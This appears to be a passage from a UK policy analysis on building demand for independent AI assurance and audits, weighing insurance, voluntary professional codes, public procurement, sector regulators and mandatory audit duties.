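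The insurer needs enough past claims to know that audits reduce losses, and AI has produced few so far. The policy must also state clearly that it covers AI. If it excludes AI, the insurer has nothing at stake, and if it doesn't mention AI, the two sides may discover only in court who bears the loss. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests about excluding AI risks, and to require explicit cover from frontier developers that sell to the state. Two of them work for an AI insurance start-up, but their argument for clear cover is sound.

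Insurance also depends on liability law. A job applicant who never learns that software rejected her will not bring a claim, so the insurer has no reason to care whether the software was fair. Two interviewees in *Going pro?* thought companies had too little incentive to buy assurance without both regulation and liability rules for AI.

techUK wrote in June 2026 that investors were requiring assurance evidence before putting money into companies, and that insurers were taking assurance into account when offering cover. It gave no figures in support, and nobody seems to have measured how often either group insists on an outside assessor. Investors would probably pay most attention to problems that could sink the company. An investor who hopes to sell within two years may care more about launching on time than about a slow-burning discrimination problem.

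### Should the profession come first?

DSIT's voluntary approach starts with the people who do the work, and Andy Burnham's government has so far kept it. The best argument for it is that the government cannot sensibly require an audit that nobody can yet define. If ministers had imposed one in 2025, they would have had to choose methods that experts still disputed, and smaller firms might not have been able to afford the paperwork. In its roadmap, the UK government judged that even setting up a regulated professional body straight away could be premature. A voluntary code and skills framework are cheap and easy to change, and they will be useful if Parliament later legislates.

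This approach could help the lender with two quotes identify the better firm, but it would do nothing about the £70,000 that the lender's applicants stand to lose. It may not produce many qualified people either, because an engineer has little reason to study for a certificate that no client asks for. In cyber security, assessors could expect work because government contracts already required the certificate.

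The Ada Lovelace Institute's Going pro? is more hopeful about markets but does not rely on them. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 assurance professionals and other experts, who named regulation and market forces as the main drivers of assurance. Because governments are turning away from regulation, the paper advises assurance firms to show clients that their work improves products. This is a good pitch, since many harmful AI systems are also bad products. A cancer detector that misses tumours in older women endangers patients and will eventually lose sales. One interviewee said that audited AI performs better, but the paper offers no measurements to support this.

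Groves and colleagues use cars to illustrate both the promise and the limits of voluntary action. Volvo developed the three-point seatbelt in 1959, gave up its patent rights and published evidence that the belt worked. Other manufacturers adopted it, and laws later required it. Volkswagen, by contrast, fitted many of its diesel cars with software that reduced emissions only during official tests, until American regulators found out in 2015.

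The two cases differ in who gets hurt. A seatbelt protects the person buying the car, so buyers may pay for it. Exhaust fumes mostly harm other people, so few buyers would have paid to check Volkswagen's figures. Customers will probably pay for AI assurance when a faulty product would hurt them, as with a chatbot that loses sales, and neglect it when the product would hurt someone else. Even seatbelts eventually needed legislation, and Britain made drivers wear them from 1983.

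The paper acknowledges that demand for third-party assurance has lagged behind supply and that market forces may be too weak on their own. It recommends subsidies for small companies and encourages buyers to require audit reports. The Ada Lovelace Institute has since put more weight on independent scrutiny. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that the institute found limited evidence that current assurance approaches work, and too much reliance on organisations assessing themselves.

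### Could public buyers and sector regulators create the demand?

techUK's answer for critical infrastructure is to use the purchases and regulators that already exist. Buckley (2026), in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, points out that most energy, water and transport organisations buy their AI, so the decision to buy is a good moment to demand evidence. If suppliers could reuse that evidence, everyone would save money. Suppose ten water companies are considering the same leak-detection software and each would pay £40,000 for its own test. A shared test for £80,000, plus £10,000 for each company to check the software on its own pipes, would cost £180,000 instead of £400,000.

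Buckley proposes that regulators publish shared expectations for assurance firms to work to. Buckley welcomes the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but argues that it is the wrong law for governing AI, and that existing sector regulators should do so instead. These regulators know their industries, and a water regulator, for example, can change its guidance faster than Parliament can amend an Act.

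These ideas are sensible, and reusable evidence is probably the most practical suggestion in the debate. But techUK represents companies that sell AI, which have an interest in avoiding new legal duties. Published expectations create lasting demand only if a regulator checks whether companies meet them. Large companies may also meet them with their own staff, as banks can under the Bank of England's model-risk principles. If ten companies reuse one report, a mistake in it affects all ten, so the shared test deserves more scrutiny than any of the separate tests would get.

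Cavanaugh and Camilleri want government to create the demand more directly. They argue that some uses of AI, especially in critical infrastructure, will need "sovereign assurance" from British firms that can evaluate models to a high standard. AISI would help set the requirements, UKAS would certify the firms that met them, and departments would have a list of suppliers to buy from. Private customers could then treat the certificate as a mark of quality.

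Unlike DSIT's approach, this plan would give assurance firms both a recognised standard and a paying customer. It also fits recent government purchasing policy. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that a cross-government directive in March 2026 told departments to prioritise British AI suppliers.

AISI's experience is with frontier models, however, which would be of limited help in writing requirements for a council's housing software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen its remit and that it must not overstretch its technical staff. Limiting the work to British firms could also leave departments with two or three qualified bidders, who might charge what they liked. It would be safer to reserve the restriction for systems whose details the government cannot show to foreigners.

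Whether public procurement helps independent firms depends on what the contracts require. In 2024 the government planned to add AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire on how an organisation governs its AI, to its purchasing rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*. Organisations complete the questionnaire themselves, so requiring it would improve their record-keeping but create hardly any work for independent firms. Brundage and colleagues propose going much further by writing audits of frontier AI into public contracts, with the strictest terms in fields such as health and defence.

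### Would compulsory audits lead to good work or box-ticking?

In *Assuring growth*, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) made the economic case for compulsion. They proposed a three-year roadmap to mandatory standards on AI risk assessment, safety and security, limited to significant risks such as those in critical infrastructure. They expected compliance to create a market for assurance technology, much as emissions standards had brought investment into climate technology. They also expected companies to be able to plan their research, because they would know what the government wanted and when. An interviewee in *Going pro?* who works on certifying AI audits preferred a shorter route, with mandatory annual audits from 2027.

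A mandate is the surest way to make a lender pay for checks that benefit its applicants. It also protects careful companies from being undercut by rivals that skip the expense. But it doesn't necessarily create demand for good work. A company that buys an audit only because the law requires one will look for the cheapest that counts, and if the law is vague about what counts, the £15,000 firm will get the contract again. One auditor working under New York City's hiring law, for example, used randomly generated scores.

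Demanding rules can also favour large audit firms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo independent audits every year. An audit specialist told Groves and colleagues that the logistics were so difficult that only very large firms could cope, and that the Big Four accounting firms had largely taken the market. A similar mandate in Britain might enlarge the industry but shut out the start-ups that the government wants to support.

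Supporters of mandates reply that legislation shouldn't wait for standards and staff, because nobody invests in either without customers. The interviewee who proposed audits in 2027 wanted to use the intervening two years to build up the industry. The argument is persuasive about staff, because a firm that knows 500 lenders will need audits in 2029 can justify training people now.

The argument is less persuasive about standards. The EU set dates for its high-risk AI rules but had to postpone them, partly because the standards were late. The interviewee's date would also have been too soon for the UK, which in autumn 2026 had no agreed framework for what an AI auditor should know. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways partly anticipated this problem. They wanted standards to become compulsory only once developed enough, and acknowledged that DSIT's existing standards were still a work in progress.

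The two positions can be partly reconciled, because a government can announce a duty before it takes effect. It could name a few uses where failures mostly hurt people other than the deployer, such as credit, recruitment and housing, and say that deployers will need an independent test in three years' time. Meanwhile, it could require the test in its own contracts and pay two competent firms to examine the same systems separately. The duty for lenders could start on time if the firms' findings on lending models roughly agreed. If they could not agree on whether a recruitment tool was biased, ministers would have good reason to delay the duty for recruitment until they could.
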